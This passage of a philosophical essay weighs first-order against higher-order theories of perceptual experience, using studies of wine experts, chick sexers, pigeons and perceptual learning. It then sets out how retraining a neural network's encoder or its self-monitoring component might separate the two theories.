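Since the silent experts might have named the wines in their heads, Croijmans ran a second experiment with 66 experts and 66 novices. A third of each group kept a string of digits in mind while smelling each sample, which makes silent naming difficult. Another third kept a pattern of black and white squares in mind, and the rest just smelled the samples. The experts again recognised the wines better, and the digits did not detectably reduce their advantage. (For colours, by contrast, repeating words aloud can remove people's usual advantage at remembering shades that have different names.)

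The digit task may not have been able to lower scores much, because everyone found the wines hard to remember. The average d′ for wines was 0.37, which means about 57 per cent correct for someone with no bias towards "old" or "new". Only 22 experts did the digit task, so the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Neither experiment found that experts' memory advantage was significantly larger for wine than for other smells, although Croijmans concludes that the advantage is limited to wine.

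These experiments cannot show whether the wines smelled more distinct to the experts. A person may recognise a wine because they perceived it clearly the first time or because they stored the memory well. Croijmans suggests that experts remember a wine as a whole, as most people remember a face. That would resemble unitization, but as with the chess masters, the grouping may happen only in memory.

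The digit task also interferes with words but not with concepts in general, so someone silently repeating "7, 3, 9, 4" may still notice that this wine is sharper than the last. And all the experts had learned their wine vocabulary years earlier, so it could have shaped their perception before the experiment. Dolan (2021), in *Wine experts' improved odor memory is independent of their ability to name*, reports a similar caution from Croijmans, who finds it hard to conceive of a way to train without language.

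Some regular wine drinkers have tasted a lot but know few technical terms. Croijmans cites a 1996 study by Joseph Melcher and Jonathan Schooler in which such drinkers remembered wines better than novices over a short interval. These drinkers are similar to the wine-only group, except that they chose to drink wine, and people with a good memory for flavours may be more likely to take it up.

### Better noses or better knowledge

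*Exploring the nature of wine expertise* (Parr, White and Heatherbell, 2004) compared 14 wine experts with 14 novices. The experts were better at recognising odours they had smelled earlier, but the two groups were about equally sensitive to smells and equally good at identifying them. If practice changes sensation, experts might be expected to be more sensitive, but a comparison of so few people could have missed a moderate difference.

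Parr and colleagues found that both groups remembered odours better after trying to identify them than after rating how pleasant they were. This may not conflict with Croijmans's results, because Croijmans compared naming with silent smelling, not with another task. Rating pleasantness may have drawn people's attention away from what made each odour distinctive, in which case naming may not have helped at all.

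A review that Croijmans cites concludes that experts may not be more sensitive to smells in general but may detect fainter traces of the smells they work with. That would be a change in sensation, though a rather narrow one. The first-order account mainly requires experts to get better at telling strong smells apart, which is a different ability from detecting faint ones. Equal scores for experts and novices on a general test of sensitivity are therefore poor evidence that experts have only gained knowledge.

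Coffee professionals taste routinely but spend less time than wine professionals reading and writing descriptions, so studying them helps separate the effects of tasting from those of talking. Croijmans asked both kinds of expert to describe wines, coffees and other smells and tastes. According to the coffee magazine Sprudge, 22 wine professionals, 20 coffee professionals and 21 laypeople took part. The wine experts described wines more consistently than laypeople, but the coffee experts were no more consistent than laypeople about coffee. The coffee experts did use more words for sources, such as "vanilla", and fewer evaluative words than laypeople.

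So years of tasting do not automatically produce a consistent vocabulary, and practice with words seems to contribute something of its own. The wine and coffee experts may also have differed because wine has a more settled vocabulary than coffee. A natural next step is to test whether the coffee experts can tell coffees apart much better than laypeople, which this experiment did not do. If they can, that would show that discrimination can improve without vocabulary improving equally.

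### Learning names for smells and birds

Rabin (1988), in *Experience facilitates olfactory quality discrimination*, comes closer to the ideal experiment because he trained novices and then tested their discrimination. He tested 56 adults, in four groups of 14, on seven unfamiliar odours of equal strength. Most of the groups had trained for about an hour the day before.

- **The label group** chose a name for each odour and practised the names over 12 rounds, with correction.
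- **The profile group** smelled each odour 12 times and silently rated how well 146 adjectives described it.
- **One control group** learned names for seven different odours.
- **The other control group** had no training.

Everyone then smelled 84 pairs of odours and said whether the odours in each pair were the same. Rabin's measure of sensitivity, A′, corresponds to the share of correct answers in a two-alternative forced choice. It was 0.94 for the label group, 0.88 for the profile group, and about 0.82 for both control groups. Since learning names for other odours did not help, the benefit came from experience with the odours in the test.

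The label group, which learned names for the odours, did better than the profile group, although both sniffed the odours equally often. This is weaker evidence for names than it first appears, because the label group also had more relevant practice. Its members met the odours in mixed order and had to decide each time which of the seven they were smelling, and the experimenter corrected their mistakes. The profile group spent eight minutes on one odour before moving to the next, and Rabin notes that they never had to work out what made each odour unique.

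The result fits attentional weighting better than an explanation based on finer descriptive concepts. To name an odour reliably, a person has to find something that sets it apart from the other six. If finer concepts were what mattered, the profilers might have been expected to do best, since they applied 146 adjectives to each odour while the label group needed only one name.

Rabin acknowledges that he did not include a group who only smelled the odours, so he cannot say what the profilers gained from the adjectives. He also cannot rule out that names helped people remember the first odour in each pair during the two or three seconds before the second. But by the end of training, the label group still named only about five of the seven odours correctly, so they are unlikely to have done so well merely by comparing names.

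Rabin's second experiment reduced the role of memory. Ten people smelled an odour on its own and then either the same odour again or the same odour with a weaker one mixed in. The added odour was in only one of the jars, so people were not comparing it with a remembered sample of itself. They missed an unfamiliar addition more than 45 per cent of the time and a familiar one about 30 per cent of the time, so familiarity seems to have made the added odour easier to notice. But Rabin counted an odour as familiar only if a person both rated it as familiar and named it consistently, so the experiment does not separate the effect of names from the effect of exposure.

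*The training and transfer of real-world perceptual expertise* (2005) describes an experiment that kept exposure equal. People learned to classify ten kinds of owl and ten kinds of wading bird, either by species ("eastern screech owl") or only by family ("owl"), with the same number of trials for each. Learning by species carried over better when people later judged whether two new birds belonged to the same species, so exposure alone does not explain the advantage. But the names may not explain it either, because a person who has to separate ten species must look for differences that someone sorting owls from wading birds can ignore. To isolate the effect of the names, the experimenters would have needed another group who practised matching birds of the same species without learning their names.

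Some learning about smells seems to happen without any help from names. Adults who practised for ten or eleven days with one nostril, learning to tell apart odour molecules that are mirror images of each other, improved only with that nostril. A new name or concept should have helped just as much with the other nostril.

### A one-minute lesson in chick sexing

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females on the first day, before spending money to feed birds that will never lay. Professional chick sexers look inside the chick's vent for a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead. They can sort about 1,000 birds an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy.

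The psychologist Irving Biederman had looked at pictures of these beads on and off for almost two decades. The males were in one column and the females in the other, but he could not see what distinguished them. He then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and found a simple difference. The male bead bulges outwards, while the female bead is flat or curves inwards.

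Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested whether novices could use this difference. The novices sorted 18 of the pictures, half of which showed male chicks. After one group spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet, their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. Sixteen people who sorted the pictures twice without instruction fell from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals scored 72 per cent.

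The instructed novices had not overtaken the professionals at the real job. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and a professional handling a live chick can press on the bead to see its shape better. If the pictures were weighted by how often each type occurs, the professionals would have scored 84 per cent and the instructed novices 90. The change in the novices' mistakes is more impressive than their scores. Before the lesson, how hard novices found each picture was barely related to how hard professionals found it (a correlation of 0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, so the novices were probably using much the same information as the professionals.

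No other experiment provides stronger evidence for the role of concepts. At least for these pictures, one minute of verbal instruction produced a result that two decades of occasional looking had not. The implications for experience depend on what people learned from the instruction.

The first instruction on the sheet was to look between two large lobes near the bottom of the picture, or just above them. The sheet then described the shape there as round, like a watermelon, in males and flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree, in females. Readers already had the concepts of roundness, flatness and pointedness, and they learned where to apply them and which shape went with which sex. They arguably also acquired the concept of a male bead, since they could now reuse it in thinking about other chicks, but this was a concept of something in the chick, not of their own visual states.

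The experiment also does not show that the pictures came to look different. Once people know which part of the picture matters, they can presumably tell a bulge from a hollow without a lesson. Biederman and Shiffrar give a similar rule that tanks with a completely rounded rear turret belonged to the Warsaw Pact. A person who learns this rule can sort the tanks at once, but there is no reason to think that curves now look different to him.

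An experimenter could separate the two parts of the lesson by giving some novices only an arrow pointing to the bead. Because they would not know which shape meant male, they should be tested on whether they can tell if two beads have the same shape. If they did as well as novices who had read the whole sheet, any improvement the sheet made to perception of the beads would have come from directing attention. If the descriptions of the shapes helped further, concepts would have contributed something beyond that.

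The five professionals had learned without such a sheet, and none remembered seeing simple diagrams in training. They sorted live birds while experts checked their work, and they estimated that reaching 95 per cent accuracy took 2.4 months on average. Practice with correction was therefore enough, though slow. Mastering the rarest types took them several more years, and they said they did it by matching birds to types they had seen before. The sheet does not cover this part of their skill.

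Richard Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, thinks that training works mainly by directing attention. He suggests that the instructor draws the learner's attention to the right feature, and the learner then learns the rest unconsciously over many repetitions. He argues that simply learning a rule cannot explain the skill, because a person who does so remains aware of using the rule, while experts sort chicks quickly without knowing how they do it.

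Horsey quotes a chick sexer who said of one bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Taken literally, this is the opposite of what the wine-tasting argument would lead us to expect, because the expert's answers have improved but he isn't aware of the difference that guides them. A HOT theorist can accept that some expertise works this way and say that wine tasting is a different kind. The sexer may also have seen something he lacked the words for, so the remark is only suggestive.

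### Learners without the vocabulary

Experimenters can leave vocabulary out by training animals. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) rewarded pigeons with food for pecking one button when they saw a slide of malignant breast tissue and another when they saw a benign one. At each magnification, a bird first trained on 24 slides for 15 days, with 144 trials a day. After five more days of training that added rotated versions of those slides, it was tested on 24 new slides. Any answer on the new slides earned food, so the birds could not learn the right answers during the test.

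The pigeons sorted the new slides successfully, so they hadn't just memorised which button went with each picture. Other pigeons learned to detect the tiny calcium deposits in breast X-rays that can indicate cancer. But Levenson and colleagues had less success training birds to classify suspicious masses in X-rays, which radiologists also find hard. The birds memorised the training pictures and failed with new ones.

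The pigeons are very unlikely to have acquired a concept of cancer, let alone of their own visual states, so it is possible to learn to sort complicated medical images without either concept. This counts against the view that expert sorting requires such concepts, though Rosenthal does not hold that view. It is less clear whether the pigeons' perception changed. They may have seen the relevant textures from the first day and learned only which ones led to food.

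Experiments on insects come closer to showing a change in perception. According to an abstract in *Sample records for odor discrimination learning*, insects that learned to respond differently to two similar odours became better at telling them apart. The two odours also came to produce less similar patterns of activity in the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning about smells. Training with only one of the odours did not have this effect on the brain. Learning to discriminate the odours seems to have changed a first-order state in an animal that few people would say has thoughts about its own sensations.

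Human infants are a harder case. Ned Block argues that they perceive colours without having colour concepts. Infants can tell colours apart, but they cannot use colour to keep track of an object that goes out of sight, and children under three have trouble learning colour words. Berger and Rosenthal reply that infants may fail to track the object because their attention is limited, and that they may have simple colour concepts. These findings concern what infants can discriminate, not what they learn by practice. The nine-month-olds in Fiser and Aslin's experiment learned which shapes went together, but nobody tested whether they had become better at telling the shapes apart.

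Experimenters can keep adults from applying their concepts to what they are learning. In 2001 Takeo Watanabe, José Náñez and Yuka Sasaki gave people a task with letters in the middle of a screen while dots moved in the background. A few of the dots drifted in the same direction, but too few for people to identify it. After many sessions, people had become better at judging that direction when the drift was strong enough to see. According to Scientific American's *Study Suggests People Can Learn without Paying Attention*, researchers had thought that people needed to concentrate on a movement to learn to perceive it better.

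People could hardly have learned by thinking "I am seeing a drift to the upper left" if they could not detect the drift, so the result is good evidence that perceptual learning does not require a higher-order thought about the stimulus during practice. It is also a problem for Horsey, who relies on research suggesting that unconscious learning occurs only when people attend to the relevant information.

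Exposure alone may still not be enough for learning. In a later experiment, people learned only the direction of motion that coincided with the letters they were looking for. Finding those letters may have triggered a signal that strengthened whatever else the brain was processing at the time. In *Visual perceptual learning of a primitive feature in human V1/V2*, Wang, Tamaki and colleagues (2021) also attribute the learning of a background motion to unconscious processing, and place that learning in the first two visual areas of the cortex.

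A HOT theorist can accept all of this by adopting the mixed view. Watanabe and colleagues tested how well people judged the direction of the dots, not how the dots looked. When people finally saw the stronger drift, they could have had thoughts about seeing it, using concepts they had before the experiment.

### How little a concept requires

The HOT theorist can also deny that these learners lack concepts. Berger and Rosenthal argue that people who doubt whether animals and infants have concepts usually set the standard too high. Some philosophers require language, and others a good deal of rationality, though even adults often reason badly. Berger and Rosenthal don't commit to a single alternative, but they describe one on which being able to infer one thought from another is enough. They cite evidence that infants and some birds can make simple inferences.

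By this standard, practice could easily supply concepts. Imagine a member of the wine-only group who has tasted 40 wines and learned no terms. He notices that Monday's wine was sharper than Tuesday's and Tuesday's sharper than Wednesday's, and concludes that Monday's was sharper than Wednesday's. He can now compare new wines with Tuesday's. In effect he has acquired the concept "sharper than Tuesday's" without being taught it or saying it aloud.

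This plausibly describes what happens to people who drink a lot of wine. It also explains why Croijmans found that naming made no difference, since an expert who thinks in comparisons has little need for names. The regular drinkers with a poor vocabulary would have had such concepts too.

The argument is less convincing for the pigeons, because a bird can learn to peck a blue button at certain textures without inferring anything. An animal that draws inferences about objects has concepts of them by Berger and Rosenthal's standard, but under HOT theory it would also need some concept of seeing or tasting to have a higher-order thought. They propose this low standard to explain how animals and infants might perceive a dog as a dog, which does not require any thought about perception.

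The reply also threatens to make the account untestable. If the wine-only group came to taste finer differences, a HOT theorist could say that its members must have formed comparative concepts, and if they did not, that they had failed to form them. As long as the change in experience is the only evidence for the concepts, every result of the four-group experiment fits the account.

The remedy is to test for the concept separately. For example, in *Visual and olfactory oddity learning in rats*, Thomas and Noble (1988) gave rats oddity problems, in which the animal has to choose the object that differs from the others. The rats solved problems that used the same objects repeatedly, but they could have done so by remembering which object earned the food. When every problem used new objects, they did no better than chance. With smells, two of the three rats succeeded from the second trial of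 each new problem onwards, but none did better than chance on the first. A rat with a concept of the odd one out should have been able to apply it on the first trial.

An experimenter could give drinkers a similar test after training. They would rank unfamiliar liquids, such as fruit juices and diluted vinegars, by sharpness without practice or correction. They would also have to infer how two liquids compared from how each compared with a third. Suppose some drinkers failed this test, but their matches and similarity judgments showed that the wines had come to taste more distinct to them. That result would be evidence against the claim that experience becomes finer only through new comparative concepts. If only the drinkers who passed showed the change, concepts would seem more important, though these drinkers might just have learned more overall.

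Passing the test would show that a drinker had a concept of sharpness in liquids, not of sharpness in his own sensations. But adults clearly have concepts of their own sensations as well. Someone who drinks orange juice after brushing his teeth knows that the juice only tastes bitter to him and has not gone off. A novice can make this distinction before he takes any wine course. So a HOT theorist has to show that training makes such concepts finer, and that experience changes as they become finer.

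A better test would teach the concepts after the tasting. Suppose the wine-only group finished a month of tasting and then had an hour of instruction without drinking any wine. Half would learn concepts for the differences among the wines, and the other half would hear only which parts of the taste to attend to. If the wines then tasted more distinct to the first half alone, while forced-choice scores did not change in either half, practice and attention would not easily explain the result. If the two halves changed equally, the concepts would have added nothing to the advice about attention. A HOT theorist could still insist that the second half had silently formed the same concepts during the hour, but would need evidence for this other than the change it was meant to explain.

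## What each account predicts for a retrained AI system

An engineer can try to retrain the part of an artificial neural network that represents its input while freezing any part that represents the network's own states. Nobody can do the equivalent with a wine taster, retraining his palate while holding his awareness of it fixed. Neither the first-order account nor higher-order thought (HOT) theory shows that such a network has any experience, but a defender of either can say how retraining should change its experience if it has any.

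### Embeddings and fine-tuning

A neural network's encoder turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its readout turns the embedding into an answer. The numbers can be treated as coordinates in a space, where inputs that the network treats alike usually lie close together. Researchers call the pattern of distances between embeddings the network's representational geometry.

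Fine-tuning means taking a network already trained on one task and training it further on another, usually with far fewer examples. After each batch of examples, a program compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, or weights, to reduce the error. The engineer can freeze some of the weights or let them all change.

An embedding space looks a lot like a quality space. But Rosenthal measures the distance between two qualities by the perceiver's ability to tell them apart, while researchers usually calculate the distance between two embeddings directly from their coordinates, whether or not the network can use the difference. Most encoders also always produce the same embedding for the same input. Without noise, even a tiny difference separates two inputs perfectly, so d′ has no finite value. Researchers comparing networks with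 people therefore often add noise to the pictures.

### The three mechanisms as changes to a space

Attentional weighting corresponds to stretching some dimensions of the embedding space and shrinking others, as in Nosofsky's model. The correspondence fails if the noise stretches too, because discrimination then doesn't improve. Suppose two wines differ by 0.1 on a network's acidity dimension, and the noise on that dimension is also 0.1. Doubling the scale of the dimension makes both figures 0.2, so d′, the difference divided by the noise, stays at 1. Stretching helps only if more noise enters at a later stage, or if a later stage compares embeddings by their overall distance. A network may also represent acidity by a pattern across hundreds of coordinates rather than a single one. Stretching a dimension also does not by itself explain why trained letters drew people's attention away from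 the place they were trying to watch.

Unitization corresponds to forming one feature for a combination that keeps recurring. A network can do this with a unit that computes

combination = max(0, part 1 + part 2 − 1)

If each part counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, a unit that multiplies the two values gives 1 only when both parts are present. With a few such units, a readout could learn the categories of line segments that Hendrickson and Goldstone used. It could not learn them by adding up evidence from single segments.

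The best evidence for unitization in people comes from speed, but speed can't reveal it in a simple feedforward network, which passes signals in one direction through a fixed number of layers. Such a network takes the same number of steps for every input, so its speed doesn't depend on how long the slowest part takes to process. An engineer would instead have to find the feature that responds to the combination, delete it, and check that the network could no longer recognise the whole but could still recognise the parts. Even then, the feature might be closer to a category label than to a perceptual unit.

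In some simulations of perceptual learning, discrimination between two stimuli improved a great deal while the points representing them moved hardly any farther apart. Differentiation seems the easiest change to match in a retrained AI system because it looks like moving two nearby points apart, but these results suggest it may involve more than that.

### Simulated learners

Wenliang and Seitz (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Modeling Visual Perceptual Learning*, took the first five layers of AlexNet, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, and added a single readout unit. The network received two noisy patches of stripes, the second tilted between half a degree and ten degrees from the first, and had to classify the tilt as clockwise or anticlockwise. It did this by computing one number for each patch and comparing the two.

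Earlier models, such as the reweighting model of Petrov and colleagues, mostly left the sensory detectors fixed. In Wenliang and Seitz's network, every layer could change. When the discrimination was finer, the network's learning transferred less to other conditions, as it does in people, and the change shifted towards the lower layers. Wenliang and Seitz also trained networks with some of the lower layers frozen. For example, if the unfrozen network reached 95 per cent accuracy and one with a frozen first layer reached only 90 per cent by the same point, they credited the first layer with 5 points. The tuning of the units changed in ways that resembled recordings from monkeys. Wenliang and Seitz think this helps to reconcile the study by Schoups and colleagues, which found changes in the primary visual cortex, with the one by Ghose and colleagues, which did not.

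Cheng, Sanayei and colleagues (2025), in *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models*, trained a similar network and asked what had happened to its embeddings. Because the pictures were noisy, each stimulus produced a cloud of points instead of a single point. Training can make two clouds easier to tell apart in four ways:

- It can move their centres farther apart.
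- It can shrink the clouds.
- It can rotate the line that joins the centres, so that it runs across the narrow side of the clouds.
- It can change the shape of the clouds without changing their total spread.

Most of the improvement came from the clouds shrinking, which they did in all five layers. Their centres did not move significantly farther apart in any layer, and in the first two they moved slightly closer together. The line between the centres rotated by about 50 to 70 degrees, but the clouds changed shape with it, which cancelled most of the benefit.

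Cheng and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in brains, using scans of 22 people who had practised judging the direction of motion for ten days and recordings from area V4 of two monkeys that had learned to discriminate contrast. Responses became less variable in both. In the people, the average responses to the two stimuli moved no farther apart in the motion areas that improved. In the monkeys, the test for greater separation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), so reduced noise may not be the whole explanation there.

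Halving the noise and doubling the gap give the same d′, so an experiment on behaviour alone cannot distinguish them, but an engineer can inspect a network to see which happened. If only the noise fell, someone who compared just the average embeddings before and after training might conclude that nothing useful had changed, because the gap was the same size. A quality space measured in just noticeable differences would nevertheless have stretched, because the same gap now contained more of them.

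In a newer simulation, the learning seems to occur in the connections to the network's output instead. Volk, Pack and Bakhtiari (2026), in *The curriculum effect in visual learning*, also started from AlexNet but connected every layer directly to the output. During training, these readout connections changed about 200 times as much as the connections between layers. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a small change in an early layer can have large effects. But when they froze the whole encoder and trained only the readout, the network learned and generalised in the same way.

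Whether a simulated learner changes its encoder depends partly on how its designer wired the readout. In the 2018 network, the readout could reach the lower layers only through the higher ones. The 2026 network's readout could draw on any layer directly, so the network could learn with little change to its encoder. Real visual systems may have some such direct connections, but the simulations cannot show how much people rely on them.

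Volk and colleagues also compared the networks with people. Both generalised better after training on differences of 5 degrees and then 1 degree than after training on 1 degree alone. The networks that generalised best had readouts that relied on fewer distinct visual features, and early training on easy examples encouraged such readouts. But when easy and hard trials came in random order, people on average did as well as when the easy ones came first, while the networks did worse. The tests of generalisation also differed, with narrower stripes for the networks and stripes with a new orientation in a new place for the people.

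All these networks are feedforward, which further limits the comparison with brains. In the monkeys that Guo and colleagues trained, V4 improved only in the later part of its response, probably because of feedback from higher areas. Feedforward networks send signals in only one direction, so their responses have no later part in which this could happen.

### What language does to the geometry

Training with words can change how an image encoder arranges pictures. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of encoder with 4.7 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. The judgments covered 1,854 objects. Some encoders had learned from images alone, some from images with category labels, and some by CLIP, which trains a network to match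 pictures with their captions.

A model that separated animals from vehicles but confused all the animals with one another could still correlate quite well with human judgments. To rule this out, Takahashi and colleagues used a program to match unlabelled objects in the human data with those in the model, preserving the distances between objects as well as possible. If a model placed dogs among other objects much as people do, the program should match the model's dog to the human dog. With CLIP models, it matched up to about 20 per cent of the objects correctly, compared with about one in 1,854 for random matching. With encoders trained on images alone, it did no better than chance, although these encoders did form rough clusters that resembled human categories.

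The language changed the image embeddings themselves, which represent objects in the world. If such a system has perceptual states at all, this would be a first-order change, so the result is weaker support than it first appears for the view that concepts make experience finer. The change is closer to the creation reading of the wine-tasting argument, on which new concepts produce new sensory qualities, than to the revelation reading. Language was also not the only influence, since a CLIP encoder learns from pictures and captions together, and the models differed in architecture and training data.

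A model can match people's judgments more closely without being better at discrimination. An image-only encoder might distinguish a terrier from a spaniel perfectly well but place them closer together or farther apart than people do. People who pick the odd one out may also use what they know about the objects as well as how they look, which would give an advantage to any model that had learned from words.

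Another study makes this last worry much harder to dismiss. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) had other models describe 906 photographs, then passed the descriptions to language models trained only on text. The embeddings of the descriptions predicted activity in viewers' high-level visual areas nearly as well as image features did. They also matched people's judgments of the photographs' similarity better than features from vision-only models did.

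Text embedders, which are language models fine-tuned on tasks such as finding sentences with similar meanings, matched human geometry better than models trained to predict the next word. This suggests that fine-tuning can bring a model's geometry closer to the human one. The comparison used different models rather than the same model before and after fine-tuning, so it is not a clean test. The match was best at intermediate layers, so measuring only the final layer would have underestimated it.

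The text models had never processed an image. They worked from descriptions written by a person or another system that had access to the images. So a system's geometry can match human similarity judgments even if the system has no visual states. Such a match is weak evidence that the system perceives anything, let alone experiences it.

### An encoder and its monitor

Suppose an encoder represents each input by a single number. Two inputs lie at 0.20 and 0.25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so

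d′ = (0.25 − 0.20) / 0.05 = 1

The system also has a monitor that represents the encoder's state. It sorts states into bands 0.5 wide, starting with 0 to 0.5. Both inputs produce states in the first band, so the monitor registers them as alike.

Now an engineer retrains the encoder and leaves the monitor alone. The second input moves to 0.40, and d′ rises to 4. The monitor still registers the two inputs as alike, except about 2 per cent of the time, when noise pushes the second input above 0.5.

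If the system has experience, Dretske's theory implies that its experience has become finer, because its states now make it much more clearly aware of a difference in the world. On Tye's theory, the experience has become finer if the part of the system that determines its beliefs and actions receives the encoder's number directly. If that part receives only the monitor's band, the new information cannot affect the system's beliefs, and the experience may be the same as before.

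Rosenthal's theory instead predicts that the inputs will seem the same to the retrained system. Its mental qualities differ more than they did before retraining, because it can discriminate the inputs much better, but it is aware of both only as states in the first band.

Other higher-order theorists need not agree with Rosenthal. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) distinguishes full-content theories from lean ones. On a full-content theory, such as Rosenthal's, a difference between two sensory states contributes to experience only if the higher-order state represents it too. On a lean theory, the higher-order state only marks a sensory state as reliable enough to become conscious, and the sensory state supplies the content. A lean theorist would therefore agree with Dretske that the retrained system's experience is finer, even if its monitor is coarse,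 as long as the monitor lets both states through.

Alternatively, suppose the engineer leaves the embeddings at 0.20 and 0.25 and moves the monitor's boundary to 0.225, halfway between them. Each input lies half a standard deviation from the boundary, on the correct side, so the monitor classifies each correctly with a probability of Φ(0.5), or about 69 per cent. No other single boundary would do better for two equally common inputs, so the monitor can't extract more information than the encoder's states contain.

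This case fits the revelation reading of the wine-tasting argument, because the first-order states have not changed but the system now registers a difference between them. If the monitor's states count as higher-order thoughts, Rosenthal should say that the two inputs have come to seem different, at least on most occasions. A first-order theorist would say that experience has not changed, and that any new answers the monitor makes possible are a response change. For Tye, the verdict again depends on the wiring. If the monitor is the only route to belief, moving its boundary makes new information available. A lean theorist would also say that experience is the same, provided that both states were already getting through.

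The monitor in this example may not be higher-order. It checks whether a number exceeds 0.225, which is what an ordinary classifier would do to decide which input had arrived. The same calculation could mean "the second input is present" or "I am in the state that the second input usually causes", and only the latter is about the system itself. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) makes the related criticism that higher-order theory leaves the format of the higher-order state largely unspecified.

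An engineer could test for the difference by making the two meanings conflict. She would present the first input, push the encoder's state from 0.20 to 0.25, and give the system, through another channel, reliable evidence that the first input was present. A system that could represent its own states should be able to indicate that its state resembled the one the second input causes, even though the first input was present. People do this when they realise that orange juice only tastes bitter because of their toothpaste. A system that only classified inputs could not express both facts. Failing the test would be a good reason to doubt that the monitor represented the system's own states, though passing it would not prove that the system had a thought in Rosenthal's sense.

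### A two-by-two test

The two halves of the example can be combined in an experiment with four copies of one system. The engineer retrains only the encoder in one copy, only the monitor in another, both in a third, and neither in the fourth. The table uses the same two inputs, on the assumption that when both parts change, the monitor's boundary moves to 0.30, halfway between the new positions. The last two columns show what would happen to the system's experience, if it had any, under a simple first-order theory and under Rosenthal's.

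| Part retrained | d′ | Monitor correct | First-order theory | HOT theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 1 | 50% (chance) | No change | No change |
| **Encoder only** | 4 | 51% | Finer | No change |
| **Monitor only** | 1 | 69% | No change | Finer |
| **Both** | 4 | 98% | Finer | Finer |

Ordinary fine-tuning is most like the row in which both parts change, so it cannot distinguish between the theories, although the other two kinds of retraining can in principle.

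The closest precedent is *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025), which describes experiments on artificial agents. To test higher-order theory, the experiments damage an agent's model of itself and separately measure how well the agent performs and how well its confidence tracks whether it is right. Studies of brain damage use the same reasoning. According to *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, higher-order theory predicts that disrupting the higher-order circuit will impair report and metacognition but spare first-order representation.

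Damage can show that performance does not depend on the monitor. Retraining adds a way to test for improvement, which is what matters for expertise. Each copy would take the same tests before and after:

- **Discrimination.** The system says which of the two inputs it received, and the engineer calculates d′ from its answers.
- **Similarity.** The system picks the odd one out of three inputs, or adjusts one input until it matches another.
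- **Metacognitive sensitivity.** The system bets on its answers, and the engineer asks whether the bets improve by more than the rise in d′ would produce.
- **Transfer.** The system meets new inputs of the trained kind and of other kinds. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, found that after training with a few hundred noisy pictures, people improved specifically with the kinds of object they had practised on, so a single overall score could hide a real gain.

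The similarity test would be the most informative. If the encoder-only copy began to treat the two inputs as dissimilar, changing the encoder would be enough to alter the kind of judgment researchers use to study how things look to people. If only copies with a retrained monitor did so, similarity judgments in this system would depend on how it represents its own states. But either result might only reflect which part the engineer had connected to the output. The test would be much more informative in a system that had developed its own monitor and its own way of making such judgments.

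Metacognitive sensitivity is easier to measure but is less direct evidence of higher-order awareness. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* observes that modern networks produce confidence estimates without plausibly having any higher-order experience. A network can base its confidence on how far an embedding lies from the decision boundary, which will separate right answers from wrong ones without representing the network's own states. Retraining the encoder alone would then improve the network's bets, and anyone who took confidence as a measure of higher-order awareness would wrongly conclude that the monitor had changed as well.

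The first practical difficulty is keeping the encoder and the monitor separate. If the engineer trains the whole system end to end, errors at the output adjust the weights in both. Freezing one part prevents this but creates another problem. In the simulations by Cheng and colleagues, training rotated the line between the two stimuli by more than 50 degrees. After such a rotation, a frozen monitor would still read the embeddings along the old direction, and it might miss the new difference for that reason alone. The engineer should therefore rotate the new embeddings back as closely as possible to their old directions, keeping the distances between them, before passing them to the monitor. If the monitor then separates the inputs, coarse awareness did not cause its earlier failure.

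Many systems also have no separate monitor to freeze. Engineers may then train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity. A probe might find that a middle layer represents which state the system is in, but it can also find information that the network never uses. To find out whether the network uses the information, the engineer has to change the activity that the probe reads and see whether the system's similarity judgments or bets change. Deleting unrelated activity of the same magnitude would show whether any disturbance that large has the same effect.

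Verbal reports are also hard to interpret. A language model trained on wine reviews could say in convincing detail that a wine had become more distinct to it, because people write such things. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes two opposite biases in what models say about themselves. They copy human text, in which speakers are conscious, but companies train them to deny being conscious. The simplest remedy is to avoid verbal reports. The engineer could use meaningless patterns that no human text describes, record only choices and adjustments, and never train the system on the expected results of such experiments.

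The experiment can settle whether a system needs a finer encoder, a finer monitor, or both to behave as people do when they say that something has come to look different. Even a perfect result would not refute either theory, though. Suppose the encoder-only copy discriminated the inputs almost perfectly but still treated them as the same in every matching and similarity test. A HOT theorist could say that it was unaware of the difference, while Byrne could say that it was wrong about its own experience, if it had any. They disagree about blindsight in much the same way.

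### The quality-space indicator

Researchers who assess AI systems for consciousness have made the quality space one of their criteria. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a report by Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), who drew 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one that satisfied the indicators.

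Four of the 14 come from higher-order theories, chiefly from the perceptual reality monitoring theory of the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. On this theory, a perceptual state is conscious when a monitoring mechanism identifies it as a reliable sign of the world and not as noise or imagination. The indicators ask for

1. perception modules that can generate their own activity or are noisy, so that there is something for a monitor to sort out
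2. a monitor that distinguishes reliable perceptual states from noise
3. a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a strong tendency to believe what the monitor marks as reliable
4. "sparse and smooth coding" that gives rise to a quality space.

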